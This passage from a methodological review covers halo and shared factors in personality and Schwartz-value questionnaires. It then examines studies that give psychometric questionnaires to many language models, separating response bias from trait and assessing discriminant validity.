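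In that analysis, the agreeableness scale loads at .41 on evaluative bias and the conscientiousness scale at .36. Bias alone would therefore produce a correlation of .41 × .36 = .15 between them, and the observed correlation is .20. Across all ten pairs of scales, with neuroticism reversed, the mean correlation expected from bias is .15 and the observed mean is .17. For extraversion and agreeableness, bias would also produce .15, but the observed correlation is .27. Items that partly measure the other trait account for nearly all of the difference. Because Schimmack estimated the loadings from the same data, these comparisons check the arithmetic more than the theory.

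The squared loadings also show roughly how large halo is in people's self-ratings. Evaluative bias accounts for 13% to 17% of the variance in each scale, while the trait the scale should measure accounts for 56% to 77%. A scale can therefore correlate with all the others and still mostly measure its own trait.

On another questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory, the three alpha traits correlate more strongly with each other, at about .25 on average, compared with .15 for the other pairs. Schimmack attributes this to a few items with mixed content. That is plausible, but these are self-reports, so we can't tell whether ratings by other people would show the same pattern.

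### The dispute over a general factor of personality

Alpha and beta correlate in many datasets, so some psychologists have placed one more factor above them. *General Factor of Personality and Its Relationship with the Dark Triad* traces the move from Digman's two factors to the single factor that psychologist Janek Musek proposed. A person high on the general factor is emotionally stable, agreeable, conscientious, extraverted and open.

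Supporters of the general factor think it reflects how well a person adapts to social life. *Beyond metacognition* lists their evidence: people with high scores are more popular, more often win student leadership positions, perform better at work and earn more. These findings suggest that the factor is more than a favourable self-impression, because classmates and employers don't see the questionnaire.

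But these correlations can arise without a general factor. Suppose that job performance depends on conscientiousness alone, with a correlation of .25, and that the Big Five are independent. The average of the five scores will still correlate with performance at .25 / √5 = .11, because conscientiousness is part of the average. A favourable self-impression may also have effects of its own, perhaps making people more likely to stand for election.

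*Beyond metacognition* also cites a correlation of .93 between the general factor and ego-resiliency, a trait that involves adapting to circumstances. Supporters take this as a clue to what the factor means. But if both scores come from self-ratings, we would also expect a correlation that high from two measures of the same halo.

Evidence from several informants is more relevant here. Some studies found a general factor that self-reports and peer reports share, and others did not. Chang, Connelly and Geeza (2012), in *Separating Method Factors and Higher Order Traits of the Big Five*, combined multitrait-multimethod data in a meta-analysis and found only weak support for a factor that holds across informants. Schimmack goes further and says that the general factor exists only in the individual rater's imagination. Because the meta-analysis found some support, a small general factor could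 still exist alongside a much larger halo.

In research on essay marking, Eckes and Jin (2022) distinguish true halo, which is real correlation between the qualities being marked, from illusory halo, which is correlation the marker adds. Someone who organises an essay well may also have good grammar, so similar marks for organisation and grammar don't prove that the marker failed to distinguish them. This is also true when a language model does the marking.

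Item wording also contributes. Bäckström, Björklund and colleagues (2020) studied Big Five questionnaires and separated items about how competently someone does something from items that only describe behaviour. Both experts and laypeople could tell them apart. Responses to the competence items produced a higher-order factor, and a general factor explained these responses better than a factor also tied to the individual traits.

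Items in Schimmack's analysis show a similar contrast. Neglecting one's duties and leaving one's belongings around are about equally good signs of low conscientiousness, with loadings of −.55 and −.50. But the first loads at −.45 on evaluative bias and the second at only −.08. A scale made of items like the second would contain much less halo. Value items mostly describe aims rather than competence, so this source of halo may matter less for them, though most people still approve of the aims they describe.

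### Values that correlate above one

The best-known problem with Schwartz's values in human data is that some of them overlap, which looks quite different from halo. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing values back in*, analysed the answers of 39,596 people in 20 countries to the European Social Survey's 21-item questionnaire, which has three items for universalism and two for each of the other values. They fitted a confirmatory factor analysis with one factor per value, and in every country at least two pairs of values were too closely related to separate.

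Three pairs caused most of the trouble. Knoppen and Saris give the correlations between the factors, which already allow for measurement error:

| Pair | Overall correlation | Countries above 1 | Countries from .90 to 1 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity and tradition | .97 | 10 | 8 | 1.59 |
| Power and achievement | .94 | 7 | 9 | 1.09 |
| Universalism and benevolence | .95 | 3 | 7 | 1.05 |

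Two real quantities can't correlate above 1. These are estimates from a model, and they exceed 1 when the model makes an assumption that the data contradict. Knoppen and Saris show how this comes about with the British figures for power and achievement. The two power items correlate at .305. If they are equally good, each must load at √.305, or about .55, on its factor. The achievement items correlate at .587, which gives loadings of about .75. Items of different values correlate at slightly more than .4, and in the model they can do so only through the correlation *r* between the two factors:

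.4 = .55 × .75 × *r*, so *r* = .4 / .4125 = .97.

The software's own estimate was .98. If the items of different values had correlated at .45 instead, *r* would have been 1.09. The model assumes that each item measures only one value, so when an item has more in common with the neighbouring value than with the other item for its own value, the model can fit this only with a higher correlation between the factors.

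Davidov and colleagues merged values that overlapped too much to distinguish. They could distinguish five to eight values in each country when they analysed the countries separately. In a joint analysis of all 20 countries, they merged three pairs of values, which left seven. *A Cross-Country and Cross-Time Comparison of the Human Values Measurements* (Davidov, 2008) covered 25 countries in the survey's second round and merged the same three pairs.

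Across the 20 separate analyses, Davidov and colleagues merged 61 pairs of values, and 59 of them were neighbours on Schwartz's circle. Both exceptions came from Hungary, where security was merged with universalism and hedonism with self-direction. Only 10 of the 45 possible pairs are neighbours, so merging at random would have produced about 14 neighbouring pairs. A tendency to approve of everything would not concentrate the merges among neighbours in this way.

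Schwartz's theory allows for some overlap between values. Davidov and colleagues compare the circle of values to colours, which shade into one another, and call the division into ten values an arbitrary convenience. When Schwartz analysed the same survey by multidimensional scaling, which places items closer together on a map the more strongly they correlate, he could draw separate regions for all ten values in 15 of the 20 countries. This test is more lenient, because the researcher decides where to draw the boundaries and two regions can lie side by side even if their items are almost interchangeable.

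### Did the choice of items cause the overlap?

Merging values loses information, and Knoppen and Saris asked what a combination of power and achievement is supposed to represent. They suspected that the overlap came from the shortened questionnaire. Its designers had picked items to cover the full breadth of each value, so two items for one value could be about rather different things.

To test this, they used two samples of 397 and 321 German students who had answered the 40-item questionnaire that the short one is based on. They estimated the correlation between neighbouring values three times: with items matching the survey's, with the full set after moving items that fitted another value better, and with pairs of items they had chosen for similarity.

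| Pair | Items matching the survey | Full set, corrected | Similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power and achievement | .89 and .84 | .58 and .52 | .56 and .52 |
| Conformity and tradition | 1.0 and 1.0 | .70 and .72 | .53 and .52 |
| Universalism and benevolence | .71 and .68 | .59 and .60 | .60 and .56 |

The two figures in each cell are for the two samples. The result for power is convincing because the item responsible for its overlap with achievement is easy to identify. The item about wanting to be rich loaded at about .5 on achievement and at only .05 and .12 on power. When power is measured by two items about being in charge, it is clearly distinct from achievement.

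The evidence is less clear for tradition, because the survey pairs an item about customs with one about modesty, while Knoppen and Saris's reconstruction pairs customs with religion and so doesn't quite reproduce the survey's problem. Their replacement items are both about being humble or content with what one has. They acknowledge that these items measure humility rather than tradition, and that their new universalism items measure only equality. The correlations fell partly because the constructs had become narrower.

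*Testing the discriminant validity of Schwartz' Portrait Value Questionnaire items* (Beierlein, Davidov, Schwartz and colleagues, 2012) repeated the analysis with 1,966 people from a representative German sample. Wanting to be rich was again related to achievement, specifically to showing one's success to others. Achievement, security, universalism and self-direction each split into two parts. The part of universalism about society correlated at .69 with benevolence and at .70 with the part about nature, so it was about as closely related to a neighbouring value as to the other part of universalism.

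Conformity had split in two among the students, but this result did not replicate. Conformity and tradition still correlated at .76 after the corrections. Beierlein and colleagues concluded that some values might have only one sound item in the existing questionnaire.

So they tried new items on 325 students, with three items for each of 11 values (universalism counted as two). After they removed two items that also measured another value, the model fitted well, and the highest correlation between any two values was .58, between security and conformity. This is good evidence that the values can be told apart in principle, though it comes from a single sample that was 77% women. Benevolence was hard to measure reliably, at .52. Almost everyone endorsed it, with one item averaging 5.58 out of 6, which left little variation for the items to share.

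### Fifteen narrower values

*Operationalizing the Theory of Human Values* (Saris, Knoppen and Schwartz, 2013) showed that the full 40-item questionnaire has the same faults as the short one. In one student sample, the analysis software flagged 78 places where the ten-value model might be wrong. For example, the item about listening to people who are different is meant to measure universalism, but it loaded mainly on benevolence in both samples. Humility correlated with the rest of tradition at only about .3.

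They propose scoring 15 narrower values instead. They split self-direction into autonomy of thought and autonomy of action, split universalism into equality and the preservation of nature, and separate humility from tradition. They keep power, hedonism, stimulation and benevolence as single values but drop any items that don't fit.

Scores for narrower values can predict behaviour better. In a sample of 321 students, valuing nature correlated more strongly than universalism as a whole with all ten environmental behaviours and intentions they reported. The correlations with having signed an environmental petition, for example, were .32 for valuing nature and .28 for universalism. The average gain was about .04, so the broad value already provided most of the predictive power.

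One weakness of the proposal is that it measures 12 of the 15 values with only two items each, and tradition with just one. Two items with nearly the same meaning will correlate highly, which makes it easier for a value to look distinct without being measured any better. Also, in one of the two samples, conforming to other people's expectations correlated at .95 with conforming to authority, as high as the overlaps the proposal was meant to remove.

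### Using people as a benchmark for models

If power and achievement correlated at .95 across a set of language models on the 21-item questionnaire, that would be no evidence that the models' values are less distinct than people's, because people produce the same result with the same items. A correlation of .95 between benevolence and security would be such evidence, because Davidov and colleagues did not have to merge that pair in any of the 20 countries.

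Overlap between neighbouring values and a factor that runs through all the values also need different remedies. Better items can separate power from achievement, but they won't necessarily stop a respondent from rating every value highly. With the new items, the overlap between neighbours in Beierlein and colleagues' data had become moderate, yet 47 of the 55 correlations between values were still positive, with a mean of .20. Self-direction and security correlated at +.24, although they conflict in Schwartz's theory. Since people's ratings also show some shared variation, a study of models would have to find clearly more of it before calling it peculiar to models.

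How much more values overlap in models than in people depends on which people are compared. The survey's questionnaire distinguished eight values in Austria and Sweden but only five in Greece, Hungary and Slovenia, and Davidov and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that the relations among values are equally strong in every country. The difference also depends on how the scores are processed. The neighbouring values security and power correlated at .29 and .17 in Saris and colleagues' student samples, but at −.74 in the representative German sample. Beierlein and colleagues had centred the German scores, which lowers correlations, though the people and some of the items also differed. A fair comparison would give models and people the same items and process their answers in the same way.

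Personality researchers could attribute most of the halo to the rater because they had several people rate the same person. The value studies used only self-ratings, so we can't tell how much of that average correlation of .20 is halo and how much is a real tendency for some people to care more about everything.

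## Many models answering the same questionnaires

A model answering a questionnaire normally rates only itself. Researchers who treat each model as one respondent therefore can't use the method personality psychologists used for halo, which was to compare several raters, and need another way to detect a shared factor. Meyer and colleagues compare answers to forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026, originally titled *The Pinocchio Dimension*) study 50 models and look for a single dimension that runs through many questionnaires. Most of these questionnaires concern personality, emotion or risk, so the results are mostly indirect evidence about values.

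### Separating a trait from a response bias

Meyer and colleagues gave 56 models 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five come from a 300-item inventory of the Big Five, and the other 24 from a battery on risk taking that includes questionnaires and tasks such as choosing between lotteries. For comparison, they used existing answers from 20,993 people for the personality inventory and 1,507 for the risk battery. They gave the models each item in a fresh conversation and required them to pick one of the allowed answers.

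The analysis starts from a simple model of how an answer comes about:

answer = midpoint + keying × (trait − midpoint) + bias + noise.

Keying is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The trait is the respondent's level of the quality being measured, and the bias is how far the respondent's answers shift up or down regardless of what the item says. The same equation applies to a choice between lotteries, where the risky option is B in some problems and A in others. A respondent who likes risk switches letters to follow the risky option, while one who likes the letter B chooses B in every problem.

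Averaging over many items removes most of the noise and leaves

- mean answer to forward items = trait + bias
- mean answer to reverse items = 2 × midpoint − trait + bias.

Solving these for the two unknowns gives

- trait = midpoint + (forward mean − reverse mean) / 2
- bias = (forward mean + reverse mean) / 2 − midpoint.

Suppose a model answers a neuroticism scale that runs from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3. It averages 4.2 on forward items such as "I worry about things" and 3.8 on reverse items such as "I keep my cool". Its trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, close to neutral, and its bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = +1.0. The forward items alone would give a score of 4.2, which looks very neurotic, while the reverse items alone would give 6 − 3.8 = 2.2, which looks fairly calm. Meyer and colleagues point out that a researcher can manufacture a profile this way by choosing the items.

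The same equations show whether a whole group of respondents differs mainly in trait or in bias. A higher trait raises the forward mean and lowers the reverse mean, whereas a higher bias raises both. If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents, then

covariance of forward and reverse means = variance of bias − variance of trait.

So a negative correlation between the two means that trait differences dominate, and a positive one means that bias differences do. If we ignore noise, bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic variance, where ρ is the correlation. None of that variance comes from bias when ρ is −1, half does when ρ is 0, and all of it does when ρ is +1.

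### Models and people go in opposite directions

The correlations between forward and reverse means were positive for every trait in the models and negative for every trait in people:

| Trait | 56 models | 51 models that varied their answers | 20,993 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +.73 | +.63 | −.73 |
| Conscientiousness | +.64 | +.57 | −.74 |
| Extraversion | +.81 | +.74 | −.75 |
| Agreeableness | +.61 | +.55 | −.69 |
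| Neuroticism | +.68 | +.59 | −.82 |

Response bias therefore accounts for 81% to 90% of the systematic differences between models, compared with 9% to 16% of those between people. The middle column leaves out the five models that gave the same answer to all 300 items. The bias share for the remaining 51 models is still about 78% to 87%, so including the other five raises it only slightly.

The sample consists mostly of small models. Only 10 of the 56 are proprietary, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini. The other 46 are open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and half the sample has no more than about 7.5 billion. Larger open models were slightly less biased, but the correlation between size and absolute bias was only −.14 to −.25 and not statistically significant for any trait.

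The proprietary models did better. Their forward-reverse correlations were weaker, though still outside the negative range found in people. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and roughly double it on openness and extraversion. Meyer and colleagues also compare each model with the average human profile across the 14 instruments that contain both forward and reverse items. On their index of bias, the average human profile scores 0.09, while proprietary models average 0.23 and open models 0.48. They prefer this comparison because averaging removes the noise in human answers. But averaging also cancels the biases of people who lean in opposite directions, so it makes individual people look less biased than they are.

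### Why reverse-keyed items lower apparent consistency

Researchers often take a high Cronbach's alpha as a sign that a scale measures something real. Meyer and colleagues found that, in models, an instrument's consistency depended almost entirely on the proportion of its items that were reverse-keyed. Across the 29 instruments, that proportion correlated at −.95 with the average correlation between items, compared with −.41 in people.

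The response model explains why. Let *t* be the share of an item's variance that comes from the trait and *b* the share that comes from bias. Once the researcher has rescored the reversed items so that high always means more of the trait, two items with the same keying correlate at *t* + *b*, and two items with opposite keying at *t* − *b*. In a long scale where a proportion *p* of the items is reversed, the average works out at about

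average correlation = *t* + *b* × (1 − 2*p*)².

If *t* = .05 and *b* = .55, a ten-item scale with no reversed items has an average correlation of .60 between items and an alpha of .94. With the same respondents, reversing a quarter of the items lowers the average correlation to .19. Reversing half lowers it to .05 and alpha to .34.

The real figures are similar. In models, instruments with few or no reversed items had an average inter-item correlation of .61 and alphas from .85 to .96. In balanced instruments the average correlation was near zero, and one behavioural task had an alpha of −.52. People were less consistent than models on the mostly forward-keyed instruments and more consistent on the balanced ones.

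Models could also produce this pattern by misunderstanding items with a "not" in them. Meyer and colleagues therefore repeated the forward-reverse analysis without the reversed personality items that contain a negation, and the correlations barely changed. They also tried ten ways of presenting the questions, including showing earlier items in the same conversation and flipping the order of the answer options. The correlation between reversed items and consistency stayed between −.83 and −.95.

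### Why this is probably neither sycophancy nor desirability

Meyer and colleagues argue against sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as the explanation for the biases they found. It is an obvious explanation to consider because developers train chatbots to be agreeable, but they say it should make models say yes too often. Instead, some models lean towards the top of the scale and others towards the bottom.

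Socially desirable responding can't explain the large bias component either, because it reverses when an item's wording is reversed and so counts as trait rather than bias. Random noise also can't explain it, because each model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size. The bias was most stable within one inventory and less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks.

This rules out desirability as the main *difference* between these models, but it could still affect their answers. If desirability shifted all 56 models' trait scores equally, the correlations across models would stay the same. The trait scores in this sample cluster near the midpoint, which suggests that any shared shift was weak, but the same may not hold for a sample of mostly large commercial models. Experiments that change how desirable the items sound can test the effect more directly.

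Meyer and colleagues leave the cause of the bias open. Part of it may be a reaction to content after all. Neither "I like to go to parties" nor "I prefer to stay at home" makes much sense for a chatbot. A model that denies having a human life would reject both, which would appear in the equations as a bias towards low numbers. This can't explain all of the bias, because the same pattern appears in lottery tasks that make no claims about the respondent's life. But Plisiecki and colleagues found that models do differ a great deal in how readily they accept descriptions of human experience.

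### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki and colleagues gave 50 models from 16 providers 45 questionnaires with 1,411 items in total, asking each model to answer as itself. They wanted to know which dimension accounts for most of the differences between models. Instead of using the official scoring keys, they built the scores from the models' own answers:

1. Within each questionnaire, they used factor analysis or a closely related method to find the main dimensions along which the models' answers varied.
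2. They kept the first dimension and gave each item a weight according to its part in it.
3. They standardised the answers to each item and added them up with these weights, which gave each model one score per questionnaire.
4. They put the scores in a table of 50 models by 45 questionnaires, standardised each column, and calculated the principal components.

A principal component is a weighted sum of scores, and the first component uses the weights that make the variance of that sum as large as possible. Here the first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance in the table and the second for 12.0%.

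The sign of a factor is arbitrary. Multiplying all its weights by −1 turns a factor for anxiety into a factor for calmness that fits the data equally well. One questionnaire's score may therefore point towards the trait in its title and another's away from it. Reversing the sign of any one questionnaire's scores leaves the 47.1% unchanged, so that figure does not show that good scores rise together on all the questionnaires. Interpreting the models' component requires looking at which items go with it.

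### What 47.1% implies about the correlations

The percentage becomes easier to interpret if we ask how strongly the questionnaire scores would have to correlate to produce it. Suppose there are *k* standardised scores and every pair correlates at *r*. The first component is then simply the sum of the scores, scaled so that the squares of its weights add up to 1. Each weight is 1/√*k*, and the variance of the component, called its eigenvalue, is

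(1/*k*) × [*k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*] = 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*.

The *k* inside the bracket comes from the variances of the scores, and the rest comes from their correlations with one another. The total variance is *k*, so the component's share is [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] / *k*. For 45 scores and a share of 47.1%, the eigenvalue is .471 × 45 = 21.2, so *r* = (21.2 − 1)/44, or about .46.

A correlation of .46 is substantial for questionnaires on subjects as different as religion, mindfulness and the need for structure. It is only a typical value, because the actual correlations vary. If every pair correlated at .46, each component after the first would account for 1.2% of the variance, but the second accounts for 12.0%.

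Some of the 47.1% would appear by chance. With 45 unrelated scores and only 50 respondents, random matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about (1 + √(45/50))² = 3.8, or 8% of the variance. The observed share is far higher, so chance alone can't explain the component.

The way Plisiecki and colleagues built the scores probably inflates the correlation between them, though. They used the leading dimension of each questionnaire, and if a response bias is the strongest influence on the answers, that dimension will consist largely of the bias. Official scores might correlate less, especially for balanced scales. Some columns also rest on very little data. Only nine models answered every item of an anxiety inventory, and only two answered every item of a coping questionnaire, for which the table lists zeros for the other 48.

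### Claiming inner experience and sounding bad

To interpret the component, Plisiecki and colleagues had three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing any model's answers. The students judged, among other things, how much each item concerns inner experience and how favourably agreeing with it would portray the respondent. The researchers could match 289 of the items to their correlations with the component.

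Items about inner experience tended to correlate positively with the component, and socially desirable items negatively. In a regression on all six ratings, the standardised coefficients were +.23 for inner experience and −.41 for desirability. Whether an item described something pleasant made no further difference. So a model that scores high on the component tends to agree that it has feelings and to agree with statements that make it look bad. One of the items most strongly correlated with the component (+.82) is about finding one's emotions overwhelming when upset.

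The component's sign is arbitrary, so we can reverse it to make the high end go with desirable answers. Part of it therefore looks like a positivity factor. But if it were purely a positivity factor, models that score higher on it would agree more with pleasant and flattering claims about inner life. The coefficient for inner experience, which was positive before the reversal, points the other way. The six ratings also explain only 22% of the differences between items, so something else could explain much of the rest.

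Yea-saying, a general tendency to agree, is a good candidate for explaining the component. Plisiecki and colleagues first argued that the component was more than this, because it was strongest on particular items. Their follow-up, *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2026), reports that scores on the component correlate at about .6 with an index of yea-saying in both the original and the new data.

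The follow-up also splits the component in two. Scale A covers distress, loss of control and ambitions that break social norms, while scale B covers warmth, absorption and a sense of meaning. Both scales measure whether a model claims an inner life, but A's items mostly sound bad and B's mostly sound good. Among the 183 open models that gave enough valid answers, the two scales correlated at +.36, whereas a preference for positive-sounding items alone would have produced a negative correlation.

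Yea-saying can account for that figure. If each scale correlates at .6 with yea-saying and the scales have nothing else in common, they should correlate with each other at .6 × .6 = .36. When Plisiecki and colleagues controlled for the yea-saying index, the correlation fell to .03. The correction is rough because the index has only four items. Only 4 of the 24 items in each scale are reverse-keyed, so by Meyer and colleagues' equations, two thirds of a respondent's bias would remain in the average score.

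The follow-up tested the 41 original models that were still available on three versions of the questionnaire: the original items, paraphrases, and new items on the same themes. The same scale correlated at .84 between versions, while A and B correlated at .27. This comfortably meets Campbell and Fiske's second criterion and is better evidence than a high alpha. But all three versions are self-ratings on numerical scales, so the .84 is closer to reliability than to agreement between distinct methods.

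### Three shared factors that are easy to confuse

Both research groups found a factor that affects many scores at once, and neither found it to be simple positivity. They describe the factor differently, partly because similar answers can have different causes. The table shows how a model would answer if only one of these causes affected its answers.

| Item | Bias towards high numbers | Positivity | Readiness to claim inner experience |
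|---|---|---|---|
| My emotions get out of control | agree | disagree | agree |
| Even little things can make me happy | agree | agree | agree |
| Good manners are very important | agree | agree | little effect |

Bias and claims of inner experience produce the same answers to the first two items. Questionnaires made up mostly of items about feelings and bodily sensations therefore can't separate the two well, and items about rules or the outside world are more useful. Positivity is easier to recognise because it produces different answers to items about happiness and items about distress.

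Meyer and colleagues' lottery tasks are strong evidence that some of the bias has nothing to do with inner experience. But Plisiecki and colleagues showed that the content of the items also matters. When they asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance of answers across models fell by 61% on average. The drop was much larger for some items than for others, and different halves of the sample tended to agree on which items these were. A habit of picking high numbers doesn't easily explain this, because it should affect all items on the same scale about equally.

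### Nonsense words and value items

One of the 45 questionnaires, Gavagai, asks about a made-up word that refers to no trait, so it can't measure one. Its first factor still accounted for 27.9% of the variance in the models' answers to its eight items. The first factor accounted for less of the variance in two questionnaires more closely related to values, with 20.2% for a 30-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values and 23.5% for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks how much considerations such as fairness, loyalty and purity matter to moral judgments.

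Models can therefore answer nonsense at least as coherently as questions about values, and a questionnaire's coherence is no evidence that it measures a real construct. But a questionnaire that covers ten values, some of them opposed, should have a weaker first factor than eight items about one word, so the comparison doesn't show that value questionnaires are worse than nonsense.

Plisiecki and colleagues' procedure found three dimensions in the models' answers to Schwartz's values questionnaire. This is somewhat encouraging, because if one response bias had driven all the answers, the procedure should have found only one dimension. It did find only one for two questionnaires on anxiety and distress, where the first factor accounted for 60% and 56% of the variance. Three is far fewer than Schwartz's ten values, but only 35 models had answered every item, and ten dimensions would be hard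 to find in so small a sample. The analysis across questionnaires can't show whether the answers distinguish the ten values, because it reduces the whole Schwartz questionnaire to one score.

Some value items seem to depend on whether a model claims a human kind of life. When the models answered as themselves, their answers to an item about seeking out pleasure varied almost 16 times as much as when they answered as a typical human. The ratio was 13 for an item about valuing one's creativity and individuality. These items belong to hedonism and self-direction, and a low score on either item could mean that a model gives little importance to pleasure or individuality, or that it treats the question as not applying to it. Scale A in the follow-up raises a similar problem for power, because it groups an item about having power as an ambition with items about distress. Nothing in Schwartz's circle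 would predict that grouping.

### An inference about forward-keyed value questionnaires

What follows is an inference from Meyer and colleagues' results. They did not test any value questionnaire, and they say that other domains remain to be tested.

All 21 portraits in the European Social Survey's value questionnaire are forward-keyed. On instruments like that, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, mostly because of bias. Suppose that the same bias runs through the whole value questionnaire, so that any two items correlate at .61 even when they concern different values. A value measured with two items would then have an alpha of

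(2 × .61) / (1 + .61) = .76,

which most researchers would accept. Scores for any two values would also correlate at .76, and correcting for unreliability would raise this to 1. Benevolence, power and security would be three names for one number. The average in Borg and Bardi's human data was only +.27.

This is probably close to a worst case. The bias was larger for the risk instruments than for the personality inventory, and smaller in proprietary models. The three dimensions in the Schwartz questionnaire also suggest that one bias does not obscure everything else. Still, a high alpha on a forward-keyed value questionnaire should count for very little until someone has measured the bias in the same models.

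Centring would remove a bias that shifts every answer equally, but it may leave little to measure. A model that answers 4 to everything has a centred score of zero on all ten values, and a model that nearly does so has centred scores that are mostly noise. Researchers who centre should therefore check the reliability of the centred scores, since the alpha of the raw scores may come almost entirely from the part that centring removes.

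Writing reversed portraits would be awkward, because rejecting one value often means endorsing another. Meyer and colleagues suggest keeping the items and reversing the response scale for half of them, which would be easier but which nobody has yet tried. A high number would then sometimes mean "very much like me" and sometimes "not like me at all". This would reveal a preference for high numbers, but not a preference for the answer "like me".

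### Profiles that repeat from one run to the next

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026) drew a more favourable conclusion from similar data. Their September paper, *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, reported that models have reproducible profiles of their own. They gave nine models seven questionnaires on personality, morality and social attitudes, five times in Chinese and five times in English. Then they trained software to recognise a model from its answers and tested it on a run excluded from its training data.

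The software named the right model from its answers alone 81% to 83% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When trained on English answers and tested on Chinese ones, it was right 78% of the time, and 73% in the other direction. The models' answers are clearly not random, and they aren't just a product of one language.

This doesn't contradict Meyer and colleagues, who also found each model's bias to be stable. A model that always picks 4 is easy to recognise. Shao and colleagues' instructions allowed a model to answer "not applicable", and after up to five attempts 13.3% of the items still had no valid answer. The software identified the model 67% to 78% of the time from the pattern of missing answers alone. A profile can therefore be recognisable even if its scores for fairness and loyalty measure the same thing.

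The missing answers also fit what Plisiecki and colleagues found. They were most common for extraversion and emotional stability, at 25% to 36%, and below 3.4% for dominance and moral disengagement (finding excuses for harmful acts). DeepSeek-V3.2 left 38% of the items unanswered and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite 2%. When researchers force a model to pick a number, as Meyer and colleagues did, some of these refusals presumably become low or middling scores.

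In another respect, the results of Shao and colleagues look more like positivity than those of the two larger studies do. Most of their nine models scored high on agreeableness, conscientiousness, fairness and care for others, and low on dominance, sadism and moral disengagement. The correlations between scores similarly separated the prosocial and emotionally stable traits from the antisocial ones. A bias towards high numbers would instead raise forward-keyed scores for both good and bad qualities. All nine models are commercial-grade, whereas Meyer and colleagues tested mostly small open ones, so positivity may replace response bias as models improve. Nine models are too few to establish that, particularly since one, Kimi-K2, differed from the rest on dominance.

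In *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 11 questionnaires in Russian and concluded that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles. On a Big Five questionnaire with equal numbers of forward and reversed items, alphas ranged from .75 to .89, which a uniform response bias can't produce. Meyer and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no consistency on balanced instruments. Unlike Meyer and colleagues, Fedorinina and colleagues put the entire questionnaire in a single prompt, which makes it easier for a model to keep its answers consistent, and many of the models later gave consistency as a reason for their choices. Their sample also contained more large commercial models.

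Positivity could also produce the same alphas. In line with this, 18 of the 22 models had raised scores on a lie scale, which detects people who claim unlikely virtues. A chatbot can truthfully deny some human failings, however, so its high score is harder to interpret than a person's. Almost all the models also scored high on neuroticism, which no respondent would do just to make a good impression.

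### How many independent models are there?

All these studies are small by the standards of research on individual differences. With 50 independent respondents, a correlation of .46 between two questionnaires has a 95% confidence interval from .21 to .65. That is precise enough to show that a shared factor exists, but not to tell whether one pair of values overlaps more than another, and a test of discriminant validity needs that comparison.

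The models are also not independent, because many come from the same company, share training data or differ only in size. If Plisiecki and colleagues' 50 models counted as 16 independent ones, one for each provider, the same confidence interval would run from −.05 to .78.

The true situation lies somewhere in between. In the follow-up, the series to which a model belongs explained 16% to 22% of the variance in scores. The usual correction for respondents who come in groups is

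effective number = number of respondents / [1 + (group size − 1) × share of variance explained by the group].

With 50 models in groups of about three and a share of .2, the effective sample size is 50 / 1.4, or about 35. This correction applies to averages, and the effective sample usually shrinks less for correlations. Relatedness on this scale makes the estimates more uncertain, but it wouldn't turn a bias share of 80% into one of 15%.

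However, an average hides large differences between families. Shao and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost the same profile, so counting both adds little information. The two Gemini 2.5 models in their study were clearly different. Plisiecki and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-pro were nearly 12 units apart on a component where the whole sample spans 19. Such large gaps between closely related models suggest that later tuning affects the scores, but only training experiments can confirm this.

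Running the same model again makes its own scores more precise, but it doesn't add an independent case for testing how fairness and dominance go together across models. Shao and colleagues calculated the correlations between their scores from 90 rows, one for each combination of model, language and run, but those rows came from only nine models. With 90 independent respondents, a correlation of .21 is enough to reach the usual 5% significance level, while with nine it has to reach .67.

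## One model answering as many personas

Researchers can have a single model answer as many personas to get more respondents than the few dozen models available. Some instead start repeated sessions of the same model in different ways. In both cases, respondents differ only because of the prompt or chance.

### Fifty biographies and two personality inventories

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) had each of 18 models answer as many personas. The final version appeared in Nature Machine Intelligence in 2025 as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-4o, are now outdated, but researchers still use the design.

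Each prompt contained one of 50 short self-descriptions, for example "I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling." Serapio-García and colleagues combined these with five ways of introducing a statement and five ways of wording the answer scale, which made 1,250 profiles. For each profile, the model answered two Big Five inventories, one with 300 items and one with 44. It received one item at a time, and its answer was the option it gave the highest probability.

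The 1,250 profiles use 50 descriptions 25 times each, so they don't amount to 1,250 independent people. If the description accounts for 80% of the variance in a score, the correction for grouped respondents gives an effective sample of 1,250 / (1 + 24 × 0.8), or about 62. Two of the 50 descriptions also seem to be of the same widowed photographer. Serapio-García and colleagues acknowledge that the variation among the profiles isn't random enough for a conventional factor analysis.

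To test discriminant validity, they correlated the five scores from one inventory with the five from the other. They then compared the absolute value of each same-trait correlation with those of the different-trait correlations in its row and column. A model passed if the same-trait correlations were higher by at least .40 on average. This test adds a margin to Campbell and Fiske's second criterion but omits their third, which compares same-trait correlations with correlations between different traits in the same inventory.

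| Model | Same trait | Different traits | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | .90 | .39 | .51 |
| GPT-4o | .90 | .42 | .48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | .87 | .39 | .48 |
| GPT-4o mini | .81 | .38 | .43 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | .80 | .39 | .42 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | .87 | .46 | .41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | .80 | .40 | .40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | .82 | .54 | .29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | .84 | .55 | .28 |
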